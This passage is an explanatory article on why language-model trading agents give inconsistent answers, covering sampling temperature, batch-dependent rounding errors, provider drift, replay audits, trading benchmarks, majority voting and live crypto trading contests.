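A firm that compares a model's live parameters with the approved ones every day would notice changes like those alleged at Two Sigma. But a language-model agent whose parameters all match can still answer "buy" in the morning and "hold" in the afternoon to the same question. Some of this variation is deliberate, because the software picks words partly at random. The rest comes from rounding errors and can persist after a firm turns off the random selection.

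### How scores become a word

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step the model calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to those probabilities, and adds it to the text. The model then scores every token again for the next position. The conversion from scores to probabilities uses the softmax formula:

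pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, pᵢ is its probability, and T is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is. Suppose the agent considering the $95 share has finished reasoning and has to write one of three actions, with scores of 2.0 for "buy", 1.8 for "hold" and 0.5 for "sell".

| Temperature | Buy | Hold | Sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.0% | 40.1% | 10.9% |
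| 0.5 | 58.1% | 39.0% | 2.9% |
| 0.1 | 88.1% | 11.9% | under 0.001% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

At temperature 1, two runs would choose the same action 41% of the time (0.490² + 0.401² + 0.109²). At temperature 0.1, they would agree 79% of the time. The formula divides by the temperature, so it can't be used at temperature zero, and the software takes the token with the highest score instead. "Buy" scores highest, so the agent should answer "buy" every time.

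A firm can also keep a higher temperature and fix the seed, the number that starts the sequence of random draws. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls the draws but does not prevent differences in the scores.

The temperature setting doesn't always work. *M-GATE* (2026) reports that some reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, do not accept a temperature of zero. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) describes models that accept the setting but still sample at their default temperature.

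### Rounding errors and other people's requests

Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, because the computer rounds 1,004 down each time. But 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010, because it rounds 1,008 up. Language models often run in a number format called BF16, which keeps only two or three significant digits.

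Each score depends on many such sums, and the order in which the chip adds the numbers depends on its workload. A server usually processes several customers' requests together in a batch. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four numbers. If the batch contains one request, the chip splits the sum between two processors and calculates (a + b) + (c + d). If it contains four, each processor already has enough work, so the chip doesn't split the sum and adds a, b, c and d one after another.

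Another customer's request can change the rounding in a fund's answer when the server processes both in the same batch, even though no information passes between them. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, identifies this as the main reason that hosted models vary at temperature zero. The lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times and got exactly the same result each time, which is evidence against the explanation many engineers had given, that processors finish in an unpredictable order. The server gives the same results for the same batch, but the customer can't see or control the batch. If a fund queries its agent when the market opens and replays the decision at midnight, the two requests will probably be in different batches.

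These rounding errors usually make no difference, because the most likely token is well ahead of the second most likely. They matter when the two are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a case in which one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. Another run gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%, so the model wrote "have" instead.

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (*Beyond Reproducibility*, 2026) repeated the same prompts 50 times and found that token probabilities between about 10% and 90% varied noticeably, while those near 0% or 100% hardly changed. The softmax formula explains why. With two candidate tokens, a small change δ in the gap between their scores changes a probability p by about p(1 − p)δ. If δ is 0.05, a probability of 50% changes by 1.25 percentage points, but one of 99% changes by only 0.05. Fu and colleagues found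 more variation in larger batches, whereas Yuan and colleagues found more in smaller ones.

### One word changes the rest

Once one token differs, the model continues from a different text, and all its later scores can change. Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature zero to describe the physicist Richard Feynman, and got 80 distinct answers. The most common one appeared 78 times, so two answers picked at random would match less than 8% of the time.

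The 1,000 answers included 80 distinct texts, but all were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are true, so answers can differ in wording without contradicting each other about Feynman's life. In a trading agent, a similar switch could turn "buy" into "hold", and later decisions would then start from different holdings.

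Longer answers give this more chances to happen. If each token had a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing, a 10-token answer would stay the same 99% of the time, a 1,000-token answer 37% of the time, and a 5,000-token answer less than 1% of the time. Real chances vary from token to token, but an agent that reasons for pages before writing a one-word order is more exposed than one that writes only the order. Yuan and colleagues ran a small reasoning model on maths problems under 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. In BF16, the model gave differing answers to more than 90% of the problems.

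### Repeatable answers cost speed

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant calculations to be "batch-invariant", meaning that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 Feynman answers were then identical, but the new calculations were slower. On a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds without the change, 55 seconds with the first version of it and 42 seconds with a later version. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that another team later reduced the overhead to about 34%.

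The slowdown can be much greater on large models, where Zhao and colleagues found that batch-invariant calculations cut the amount of text a server produced by up to 74%. Their own method processes each new prompt alone and then pads every batch to the same size, so that varying batch sizes don't change the order of the chip's calculations. This was 15% to 324% faster than the batch-invariant method. In their test, 32 prompts on each of three large models gave identical tokens and probabilities whether the prompts ran alone or together. Matching the probabilities exactly is a strict test, but each answer was at most eight tokens long, so the test could have missed later differences like those in the Feynman answers, which only diverged at the 103rd token.

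Making one customer's results repeatable can also slow down the service for everyone else. In *LLM-42* (2026), a server was handling ten ordinary requests, and adding one that had to be repeatable cut total output by 56%. This may help explain why hosted services, according to *GYROval* (2026), do not guarantee repeatability. The paper quotes Anthropic's documentation, which warns that results at temperature zero "will not be fully deterministic".

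A fund that needs exact repetition would probably have to run an open model on its own machines. It would also have to keep using the same type of chip, because batch-invariant calculations can still give different results on another type. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) addresses this problem. More precise arithmetic also helps. When Yuan and colleagues used 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit BF16 numbers, outputs diverged on only 2.2% of problems, but memory use and running time doubled.

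### Are larger models less consistent?

Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, tested five models on financial office work. The models answered questions about banks' annual filings, wrote database queries, and summarised client information in a fixed format. The researchers ran every combination of model, task and two temperatures 16 times, or 480 runs in all, and counted outputs as consistent only if they were identical. At temperature zero, they found:

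| Model | Questions on filings | Database queries | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite-3-8B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral-Medium-2505 | 56.3% | 100% | 87.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters, and the study places Mistral-Medium between 40 and 70 billion. A score of 12.5% means two runs out of 16, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.5% to 36.0%. A perfect score of 16 out of 16 is compatible with a true rate as low as 80.6%. Still, the gap between the two small models and GPT-OSS-120B is far too large to be due to chance.

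Khatchadourian and Franco conclude that larger models are less consistent, and they recommend models of 7 to 8 billion parameters for regulated work. Both work at IBM, which makes the Granite language models.

The evidence for this conclusion is thin. Only one model had 120 billion parameters, so the study can't separate the effect of its size from that of its other features. On database queries, the four other models were all perfect, including the one with 70 billion. Qwen also ran on a local machine, while the other four ran on IBM's cloud service, which may not have used the same hardware and settings for each. Willison (2025) describes how GPT-OSS-120B got different test scores depending on which company hosted it, and how the scores changed after some of the companies fixed their software.

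More direct tests of size give mixed results. Fu and colleagues compared four versions of Google's Gemma 3, from 270 million to 12 billion parameters, and found about the same variation in token probabilities in all of them, though even the largest was far smaller than 120 billion. Zhao and colleagues tested a method that generates text quickly, checks it against a repeatable calculation and discards the tokens that fail. It discarded 18% of tokens from a model with 8 billion parameters and 24% from one with 32 billion, so size may have some effect. But it discarded 45% from a 30-billion-parameter "mixture of experts", a model that sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. A small rounding error can send a token to a different sub-network, which changes the calculation much more than the error alone would.

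GPT-OSS-120B is also a mixture-of-experts model. Each mixture-of-experts layer uses four of its 128 experts for each token, according to OpenAI's *gpt oss*. GPT-OSS-120B is a reasoning model too, and either feature could explain much of its inconsistency.

Small models can also be inconsistent. Qwen2.5-7B, which was perfectly consistent in the IBM study, gave varying answers when Yuan and colleagues changed the hardware and batch size. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found differing outputs in about 9% of runs of an 8-billion-parameter model at temperature zero. A firm would learn more about consistency by repeating its own questions on the exact system it plans to use than by judging from the model's size.

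### When the provider changes the model

A fund that rents a model can also get a different answer because the provider has replaced the model or updated the software that runs it. This is called drift, and batch-invariant calculations don't prevent it. The fund may never learn of the change, whereas Knight Capital knew when it had installed its own faulty update.

A single changed answer isn't enough to tell whether the cause was chance or a real change. Suppose a fund sends the same test question 100 times over the course of each day and usually gets "buy" about 70 times. One "hold" is normal. But if the fund gets "buy" only 45 times on Wednesday, something has probably changed, because a drop that large would happen by chance less than once in a thousand times.

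Some faults seem random but have a specific cause. Khatchadourian and Franco cite a bug that Anthropic reported in September 2025, in which faulty sampling software caused random anomalies in Claude, but only at certain batch sizes. A customer would have seen occasional strange answers, but Anthropic could fix the error behind them.

### Replaying an agent's decisions

A firm that has to explain an agent's old order needs to know what the agent looked up as well as what it decided. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) sets out a framework for comparing repeated runs by whether the agent reached the same final decision, used the same tools, and used them in the same order.

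The replay should normally use the same data and tool responses that the agent saw the first time. If the agent searches today's news instead, it may decide differently only because the news has changed. But saved responses cover only the requests the agent made in the first run. If it looked up a company's sales in that run and looks up the company's debts in the replay, the test needs a rule for handling the new request.

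Khatchadourian applied the comparisons to 2,957 recorded runs on invented compliance alerts and data errors. None of the tasks involved trading. The table shows the share of cases in which every run matched:

| Model and task | Runs per case | Decision | Tools used | Order of tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, compliance alerts | 3 | 82% | 100% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, data errors | 3 | 84% | 56% | 26% |
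| GPT-OSS 20B, compliance alerts | 8 | 86% | 100% | 92% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, data errors | 8 | 94% | 94% | 94% |

The test was harder for the models that were run eight times. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, its answers will all match in 73% of three-run tests but only 43% of eight-run tests.

One of the data errors was a trade with a negative price. Claude Sonnet 4's decision was "quarantine" in all three runs, but it called the tool for alerting a person only in the first. A firm that compared only the decisions would have missed this difference.

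The measured agreement on decisions may be overstated, because the test program filled in "quarantine" when it couldn't find a valid decision in a model's answer to a data error. The logs don't show how often this happened. They also list a temperature of zero for the Claude models, although the requests never set one, so a replay based on the logs could use a different setting from the original run.

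*DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026), a follow-up with newer models, also compared what the agents typed into each tool and what came back. GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 gave their most common decision in 94–95% of runs but followed their most common full path in only 45–52%. Some of the differences were just wording, but others changed the evidence the agents received. In one case, one search term returned nothing and a slightly different one returned a record of 50 earlier cases.

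### Consistent and wrong

An agent that always gives the same wrong answer scores 100% for agreement. In one *DFAH-Bench* test, a small model was supposed to escalate any accounting difference of at least 1,000 cents. It was given a difference of 2,000 cents and chose "investigate" all three times.

Khatchadourian also tested two automatic checkers that decide whether a banking agent may go ahead with an action. Each checker judged 108 invented situations three times. Written rules set the correct answer for each situation, which was to allow the action, block it or ask for a review. The first checker, which picks from fixed categories, gave its most common answer 98.7% of the time but matched the rules only 54.5% of the time. In 46 situations it was wrong in all three runs. The second, a general language model, was less consistent, at 93.1%, but matched the rules more often, at 82.6%.

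A firm that chose by consistency alone would have picked the first checker. It never allowed a forbidden action, while the second did so twice. But the first blocked more than a third of the permitted actions, and allowed 36 actions for which necessary evidence was missing, compared with six for the second.

Temperature zero can also hide how unsure a model is. In the three-action example, the model gives "buy" a probability of 49% but answers "buy" every time, just as it would if the probability were 99%. Asking 20 times at temperature 1 would reveal the difference. But an agent that has read a false news story may well answer "buy" all 20 times.

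## The same language model trading Bitcoin five times

If a trading agent answers "buy" in one run and "hold" in another, its holdings will differ the next day, and the two runs can end the year with very different amounts of money. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in *AlphaForgeBench* by having six language models each trade Bitcoin through 2025 several times under identical settings.

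### Five runs at each temperature

Each day the model received Bitcoin's prices and trading volumes for the past 30 days, along with common indicators such as moving averages, and had to output "buy", "hold" or "sell". "Buy" put all the money into Bitcoin, "sell" moved all of it into cash, and "hold" changed nothing. The simulation had no trading costs, borrowing or short selling. The researchers ran each model five times at temperature zero and five times at 0.7. They chose 2025 because such recent prices were less likely to be in the models' training data.

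Gemini 3 Pro was the least consistent model. Any two of its runs chose the same action on 36% to 48% of days at temperature zero, and on 32% to 41% at temperature 0.7. Two runs choosing at random, with a 50% chance of holding and a 25% chance each of buying and selling, would agree on 37.5% of days.

| Model | Agreement at 0 | Agreement at 0.7 | Days at 0 when the five runs were not unanimous | Returns at 0 |
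|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 88.2% | 87.6% | 39.9% | +5% to −20% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.3% | 81.4% | not given | not given |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 83.9% | 67.9% | 53.7% | +10% to −40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.0% | 70.9% | 65.8% | +10% to −30% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 75.7% | 73.0% | 88.4% | −10% to −40% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.4% | 59.4% | 95.7% | near zero to almost −50% |

Some of these figures are uncertain. The paper also gives 79.0% for Claude at 0.7, and +40% for DeepSeek's best run at temperature zero.

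The agreement columns have a bigger problem. Zhang and colleagues describe most of these percentages as agreement between pairs of runs, but they are too high for that. Five runs make ten pairs, and if even one run differs from the others, at most six pairs agree. GPT-5.2's runs were not unanimous on 39.9% of days, so its pairs could have agreed at most 84% of the time, not 88.2%. The percentages are probably the average share of the five runs that chose the day's most common action. For Gemini 3 Pro, the table uses the comparable figure, 61.4%. This is still the lowest, but it is closer to Gemini 3 Flash's 85% than the 36–48% given for Gemini 3 Pro's pairs.

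If a model rarely trades, its runs will also agree fairly often by chance. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 both answered "hold" on about 80% of days. Five runs that answered "hold" at random on 80% of days would score about 80% on this measure, not far below Flash's 85.3%. However, the random runs would be unanimous on only a third of days, while GPT-5.2's runs were unanimous on 60%, much more often than frequent holding alone would explain.

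### What 85% agreement can hide

Over a year of daily decisions, 85% agreement still leaves many differences:

(1 − 0.85) × 365 ≈ 55 days

If the 85% is the rate at which two runs agreed, they chose differently on about 55 days. If it is the share of runs that made the most common choice, an average run departed from that choice on about 55 days, and two runs usually differed from each other on more days than that.

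One of those days can be enough to make the results differ. Suppose two runs start with $100 in cash. On the first day, run A puts it all into Bitcoin and run B answers "hold". Both then answer "hold" for 29 days while Bitcoin falls by 20%. They have agreed on 29 days out of 30, but A has $80 and B still has $100. If both answer "sell" on day 31, both will hold only cash again, but A will still have $20 less. This is path dependence, meaning that a result depends on earlier steps as well as the current decision.

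Conversely, two runs can disagree every day and earn exactly the same return. This happens if both already own Bitcoin and one always answers "buy" while the other always answers "hold".

The number of disagreements is therefore a poor predictor of how much returns differ. When the temperature rose, DeepSeek's agreement fell from 83.9% to 67.9%, but the range of its returns narrowed from between −40% and +10% to between −30% and −10%. With only five runs at each setting, one unusual run can account for much of the range.

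Zhang and colleagues suggest that one early difference can lead to different later decisions. In their set-up, an early difference could change the model's later position but probably not its later answers, because the prompt they describe contains market data and does not include the model's holdings. Two runs of an agent that sees its own holdings or reads notes on its past trades could diverge further, because they would receive different inputs after the first difference.

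*AlphaForgeBench* also warns of action flipping, or buying soon after selling and selling soon after buying. This differs from disagreement between runs, since a model could make the same flips in all five runs. The paper's introduction says that flipping persists even when the prompt sets a minimum holding period, but the appendix on the Bitcoin experiment reports no test of such instructions and no count of flips.

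The Bitcoin results also leave out the cost of flipping, because trading was free. At a fee of 0.1% per trade, 50 purchases and 50 sales in a year would use up almost 10% of the money.

### Missing memory or close calls?

Zhang and colleagues blame the instability mainly on two features of language models. The models don't remember what they did the day before, so they judge each day afresh. They also have to turn continuous signals, such as prices and indicators, into one of three actions, so a small market move can change which one they choose.

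Both could explain why a model's decision changes from Monday to Tuesday, but neither explains why it gives two different answers for the same Monday. The written rule that buys after a 5% fall also has no memory and turns a continuous price into a yes-or-no decision, but it always gives the same answer for the same prices. The five Bitcoin runs all received the same prices, so small changes in the market cannot account for the differences between them.

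A better explanation for those differences is that the models often gave two actions nearly equal probabilities. Suppose a model gives "buy" a probability of 50.5% and "sell" 49.5%, and a rounding error reverses the two. At temperature zero, the answer changes from "buy" to "sell", and the position changes from all Bitcoin to all cash. If the system instead invested in proportion to the probability of "buy", its share in Bitcoin would move only from 50.5% to 49.5%. Forcing a choice between three actions magnifies a small difference in the calculation but does not create it.

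The size of the position further magnifies the difference between runs. On a day when Bitcoin moves by 3%, two runs on opposite sides end up 3 percentage points apart. If each trade could use only a tenth of the money, the gap would be 0.3 points.

*Who Should Be on the Panel?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that supports this explanation. Each day, its trading system, FinPanel, asks several copies of one language model to judge a stock, each in the style of a different well-known investor. The copies see neither the portfolio nor any record of their earlier judgments. They choose to buy, hold or sell, and the system is always fully in the stock or fully in cash. FinPanel therefore has both features that Zhang and colleagues blame. Yet at temperature zero, on a server set up for repeatable output, identical prompts produced identical replies in more than 99.8% of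 calls.

The model was GPT-OSS-120B, which had produced the same output in only 12.5% of runs in the IBM study of financial office work. How a firm runs a model can evidently matter much more than whether the model has a record of its last trade.

The evidence for close calls is indirect, because Zhang and colleagues do not report the probabilities behind each answer. If close calls were the only cause of the disagreement, raising the temperature should have reduced agreement in every model, since random sampling makes the answers to close calls vary more. Agreement fell for DeepSeek but barely changed for GPT-5.2 and Grok. Perhaps the provider ignored the temperature setting, as happens with some reasoning models. Or the models may have written out their reasoning first, which gives rounding errors more chances to change the answer at temperature zero.

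Setting the temperature to zero doesn't reliably stabilise other agents either. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports ten repeated evaluations of programming agents in which variation between runs never decreased at temperature zero and sometimes increased.

A firm could test the explanation directly by asking the model each day's question several times and checking whether the answers split on some days and almost all agree on others. It could then trade less on days when they split.

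### Later models and other markets

Later studies in 2026 tested newer models on different tasks, so their figures are not directly comparable with the Bitcoin results. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, replayed situations recorded from their company's trading agents. In one test they removed the option of doing nothing, so the model had to pick a cryptocurrency contract and bet on a rise or a fall. They ran each of 280 cases three times at temperature 0.6. Claude Fable 5 changed its choice in 35% of cases, and two versions of Qwen 3.7 did so in about 90–95%.

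Those rates are high partly because of the test. A model must choose from dozens of contracts, many of them nearly equal options, and cannot abstain. A single change in three tries counts against it. The choices also turned out to be about equally good, scoring between 0.486 and 0.508 on a scale where random picking would score 0.5. Barton and colleagues add that the agents' strategies were loosely worded, so more than one action could fairly follow from them.

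*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) found smaller but still important differences between runs when models traded ordinary shares. The study covers 91 runs of six models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash, in three periods of the US market. The agents traded once a week, could hold up to ten stocks, and chose how much to put into each. Two runs of the same model with different random seeds ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. Runs repeated with the same seed differed by 5.4 points, although small changes to the test program between some of those runs may have contributed.

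The average returns of the best and worst models in the 2026 period were only 8.7 points apart, so a single run says little about which model is better. If returns follow a bell curve, an average difference of 5.2 points between two runs implies a standard deviation of about 4.6 points. Suppose a firm wants to know whether one model really earns 3 points more than another. The number of runs per model, n, has to be large enough for 3 points to equal two standard errors:

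2 × 4.6 × √(2/n) = 3, so n ≈ 19

Even 19 runs of each model would only show which did better in that period, because every run would trade in the same market. The other model might do better the next year.

Some systems vary much less between runs. *EvolveTrade* (2026) repeated its tests, each covering about a month, three times and found standard deviations of 0.15 to 0.66 points for two simpler agents running GPT-5-mini. If the differences were independent from month to month, the standard deviations would grow to between 0.5 and 2.3 points over a year, still well below the figure implied by Wang's results.

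Language models are also inconsistent when they do research. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), models judged several times whether the same simulated data contained predictable returns. Among the three leading models, two runs of the same model reached opposite conclusions 12% of the time for the most consistent and 20% for the least consistent. A smaller open model, Qwen3-32B, was much less consistent. When the data contained a weak pattern, all three of its runs agreed on only 15% of samples.

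This variation makes it hard to tell whether rewriting an agent's prompt has improved the agent. *Governed Self-Evolution for Autonomous Investing* (2026) describes an investing system whose developers also rerun the unchanged prompt on the recorded inputs. They judge the effect of a new instruction against the differences that appear without it.

An agent may follow a limit on its total exposure quite reliably even if it chooses different stocks each time. Wang added a rule that GPT-5.6 Luna should keep 30% of its money in cash when the market looked uncertain or risky. The share it held in stocks fell in all six pairs of runs, by an average of 30.3 percentage points.

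### Letting the model write the rule

In their second experiment, Zhang and colleagues had the same six models write programs from descriptions of trading strategies instead of making each day's trading decision themselves. The models wrote 35,190 programs in all, five for each description at each temperature tested. An ordinary backtesting engine then ran the programs on daily prices for Bitcoin, Ether and five US technology stocks from 2021 to the end of 2025.

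The researchers used 270 of the descriptions to compare temperatures. The easiest included every rule and number, such as buying when an indicator falls below 30. Harder descriptions left out some numbers, and the hardest stated only a goal, such as following trends while limiting losses.

The main measure was the Sharpe ratio, the average return above that of a safe investment, divided by how widely returns vary. Averaged over all 270 descriptions, each model's ratio differed by less than 0.008 between temperature zero and 0.7. The differences were larger for descriptions that gave only a goal. For these, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.734 at temperature zero and 0.705 at 0.7, and DeepSeek scored 0.329 and 0.304.

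These averages make the method look more repeatable than it is. Each overall figure averages 9,450 backtests, covering 270 descriptions, seven assets and five programs. Two averages over that many backtests can match even if the individual programs differ a lot.

The variation among programs written for the same description is a better comparison with the Bitcoin runs. For another 633 descriptions, taken from brokers' reports, research papers and similar sources, this variation was typically under 2 percentage points of annual return. The Bitcoin runs in the table ended 25 to 50 points apart. Part of the gap comes from the test itself, because averaging over five years and seven assets smooths out differences, and a detailed description leaves the model less to decide. But the gap is so large that having the model write the rule once is very likely more stable than asking it for a new decision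 every day.

Zhang and colleagues say this works partly because a program can track its own state, which a language model does not do. But they told the models to write programs with no memory of earlier trades, and the engine tracked the position, as the simulation did in the Bitcoin experiment. The programs were stable without memory, which is further evidence that missing memory did not cause the differences between the Bitcoin runs.

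The main advantage of having the model write a trading program is that the random step happens before any trading. Asking five times still produces five different programs, but a firm can read them, test them and choose one. From then on, the same prices produce the same orders, so a replay will match the original trades. Gemini 3 Pro was the most erratic of the six models when trading Bitcoin directly, but the strategies it wrote had the highest average Sharpe ratio.

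That ranking does not show that its strategies would make money in future. The models' training data probably covered much of the 2021–2025 period, and the paper gives the trading cost as 0.1% in one place and zero in another. Unlike a language-model agent, these programs cannot take account of the news, because they could use only prices, volumes and indicators calculated from them. Like any written rule, they can also go out of date.

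### Taking a vote

A firm that wants the model to keep deciding each day can ask it several times and follow the majority. This makes the answer more repeatable, but it helps least when the model is unsure. Suppose a model chooses only between "buy" and "hold", and each answer is independent:

| Answers per vote | Model says "buy" 90% of the time: two votes agree | Model says "buy" 60% of the time: two votes agree |
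|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 52% |
| 5 | 98% | 57% |
| 25 | over 99.9% | 74% |

When the model gives one answer much more often than any other, a vote of five answers is nearly always enough for a consistent result. When its answers are almost evenly split, two votes of 25 answers each still disagree about a quarter of the time, and the firm pays for 25 times as many answers as it would without voting.

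Voting also makes a mistaken preference more likely to prevail. If the model says "buy" 60% of the time and "hold" is the right decision, a single answer is wrong 60% of the time, but the majority of 25 answers is wrong 85% of the time. Voting improves accuracy only if each answer is more likely to be right than wrong, and counting how many answers agree does not reveal whether it is.

Li, Gonsalves and colleagues (2026), in *TRUSTTRADE*, apply the idea to the information behind a decision. In their system, several language models separately collect reports on a company's accounts, its market prices, the news and public sentiment. Software splits the reports into individual claims and groups those that have similar meanings and numbers. It then scores each group:

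score = α × support + (1 − α) × cohesion

Support is the share of reports that contain the claim, cohesion is the average similarity of the claims in the group, and α sets the balance between the two. Suppose three of four reports say that sales grew by about 8%, and the fourth says 80%. If the three matching claims have a cohesion of 0.9 and α is 0.5, the 8% claim scores 0.825. The 80% claim scores 0.125, because it has no matching claims and its cohesion is counted as zero. The system gives the low-scoring claim less weight, which is sensible if one model has misread a decimal point.

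Li and colleagues tested the method on Apple, Google and Nvidia shares in early 2024. Adding the consensus filter raised the average return from roughly 10% to 26%, but the maximum drawdown, the largest fall from a peak, also rose from about 3% to 8%. The return per point of drawdown hardly changed, so the filter may mainly have made the system take larger risks. The full system also did well from 1 January to 18 February 2026, when it could use only information available at the time of each decision. A seven-week test on three large technology stocks is too small to show that this performance would last.

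The system also may not solve the problem in the Bitcoin experiment. Li and colleagues measured stability by checking whether decisions at earlier stages matched the final one. They did not run the whole system repeatedly and compare the results, so it could be consistent from stage to stage and still buy in one run and sell in the next.

They acknowledge that consensus can suppress correct evidence that only a minority reports. If one model finds a new court filing accusing the company of fraud while three others repeat last week's good news, the filing gets the low score. Models that read the same false story, or learned the same mistake in training, can agree without independently confirming anything.

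FinPanel also did no better with eight simulated investors than with six, and a manager model that read all their arguments earned only a few percentage points more than a simple majority vote. Choosing investors whose styles suited the stock mattered more. The selected panel returned an average of 16.1% in 2025, but buying and holding the same eight stocks returned 21.3%.

In Wang's results, all five models that traded regularly preferred stocks with the most positive news, but this shared preference did not help them. The correlation between a stock's news score and its performance against the market over the next five trading days was 0.004, or practically zero. When Wang gave two of the models headlines about the wrong companies, the models' returns did not fall by a statistically significant amount.

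## Language models trading in live markets, and audits of their decisions

The Bitcoin experiment used past prices and simulated money, with no trading costs. In October 2025, six language models began trading real money in a contest called Alpha Arena. *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, a post by Nof1, the start-up that ran the contest, describes the set-up and many of the models' mistakes.

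### Six models with $10,000 each

Each model received $10,000 to trade perpetual futures on six cryptocurrencies for about 17 days. These contracts let a trader bet on a rise or a fall in price, usually with leverage. Every two or three minutes, a program sent each model recent prices, trading volumes, common indicators and the state of its account, but no news. The model chose what to trade, how much to borrow, and at which prices to take a profit or accept a loss, and no person approved the trades.

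On 19 October, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had $10,259 in its account and bought 0.62 Bitcoin at $108,026, a position worth about $67,000. It planned to sell at $111,000 for a profit or at $106,361 for a loss. It kept the position through 443 consecutive decisions over almost 16 hours, until the price reached $111,000 and the system sold automatically. The trade made about $1,840, or 18% of the account. If Bitcoin had first fallen 1.5% to $106,361, Claude would have lost about $1,030, or 10% of the account.

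Malik (2025) reports in *Alibaba’s Qwen3-Max Tops Crypto Trading Challenge Against Five AI Models* that Qwen3-Max won the challenge with a return of 22.32%. DeepSeek gained 4.89%, and GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude and Grok 4 lost money.

In early test runs, the models made many quick trades for tiny gains, and fees used up the profits. Nof1 responded by requiring an exit plan for each trade, encouraging fewer and larger positions, and adding leverage. But exchanges usually charge fees on the size of the position, so leverage raises them relative to the account. At an assumed fee of 0.05% each way, opening and closing Claude's $67,000 position would cost $67, or 0.65% of its account. *Qwen Wins Alpha Arena AI Trading Battle* (Liana, 2025), a post on a software company's blog, reports that Gemini made 238 trades and paid about $1,331 in fees. If that is right, fees cost Gemini 13% of its starting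 money.

The models made some very basic errors in the test runs. The prompt at first listed prices from newest to oldest and included an explanation of the order, but several models still read them in reverse, which makes a rising price look like a falling one. Listing the oldest price first fixed the problem. A smaller Qwen model bought at 4,463.7 and planned to take a 0.5% profit, but it wrote the target price as 4,477.47 instead of about 4,486. It later identified the mismatch and kept the position instead of taking the profit.

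The models also had to rate their confidence in each trade from 0 to 1, and Nof1 tied the size of each position partly to that rating. Qwen3 routinely gave the highest ratings and GPT-5 the lowest, but the ratings seemed unrelated to how well the models traded.

### Skill or luck?

On 20 October, less than three days into the season, Claude was up 23%, which was more than Qwen's winning return. Claude finished the season with a loss.

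Luck alone could easily have produced a winner like Qwen. Suppose that none of the six models has any skill, and that each account's daily return averages zero with a standard deviation of 5%. That is not an extreme assumption for a contest in which Claude's account grew by 20% in 16 hours. Over 17 days, the standard deviation of the total return is:

5% × √17 ≈ 20.6%

Each model would then have about a 14% chance of gaining 22% or more. If the six accounts were independent, there would be about a 60% chance that at least one did so. The real accounts traded the same six coins, so they were probably not independent, but a 22% gain by the best of six is still weak evidence of skill.

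Repeated runs, as in the Bitcoin experiment, would not settle the question, because they would all cover the same 17 days. A model that tends to bet on rising prices will look skilful in every run if prices rise. Nof1 acknowledges that its rankings changed between test runs and that a single season cannot identify the best trading model.

Later rounds went worse. Season 1.5 began on 19 November 2025, according to a listing on the prediction-market site Struct. A Bloomberg article republished by ThinkAdvisor (2026) describes four contests in which eight models traded US technology stocks for two weeks, again with $10,000 each. Instructions varied by contest, for example to trade defensively or to use high leverage. Only six of the 32 results were profitable, and the accounts together lost about a third of their money. In the contest that showed models how their rivals were doing, Grok 4.20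 made 158 trades and did best, while Qwen made 1,418 trades. This difference fits the problem with fees in the early runs, but two models are too few to show that trading less caused the better result.

The article also cites Jim Moran of the blog Flat Circle, who counted 11 public trading contests. Every contest had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two of them. Someone who looked only at the winners would therefore find an apparent success every time.

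A much larger group of agents did no better. Barton and colleagues recorded more than 500 agents that their company's users had created to trade crypto derivatives between June and August 2026. The agents made a profit on 41% of their completed trades, compared with 50% for similar private traders on the same exchange. Large wins can make up for frequent losses, but these agents did not make money as a group.

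In the blog post *When AI Trading Works, You Won't Hear About It*, Moran calls the results of such experiments so far indistinguishable from random. As the title suggests, a firm with a profitable agent would have good reason to keep it secret, so public contests may miss the best systems. Moran adds that agents in these contests lack the research and fast execution of a large hedge fund. The public results are therefore good evidence against giving a general-purpose model money and a short prompt, but much weaker evidence about what a well-equipped firm could do.

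### What goes wrong in backtests

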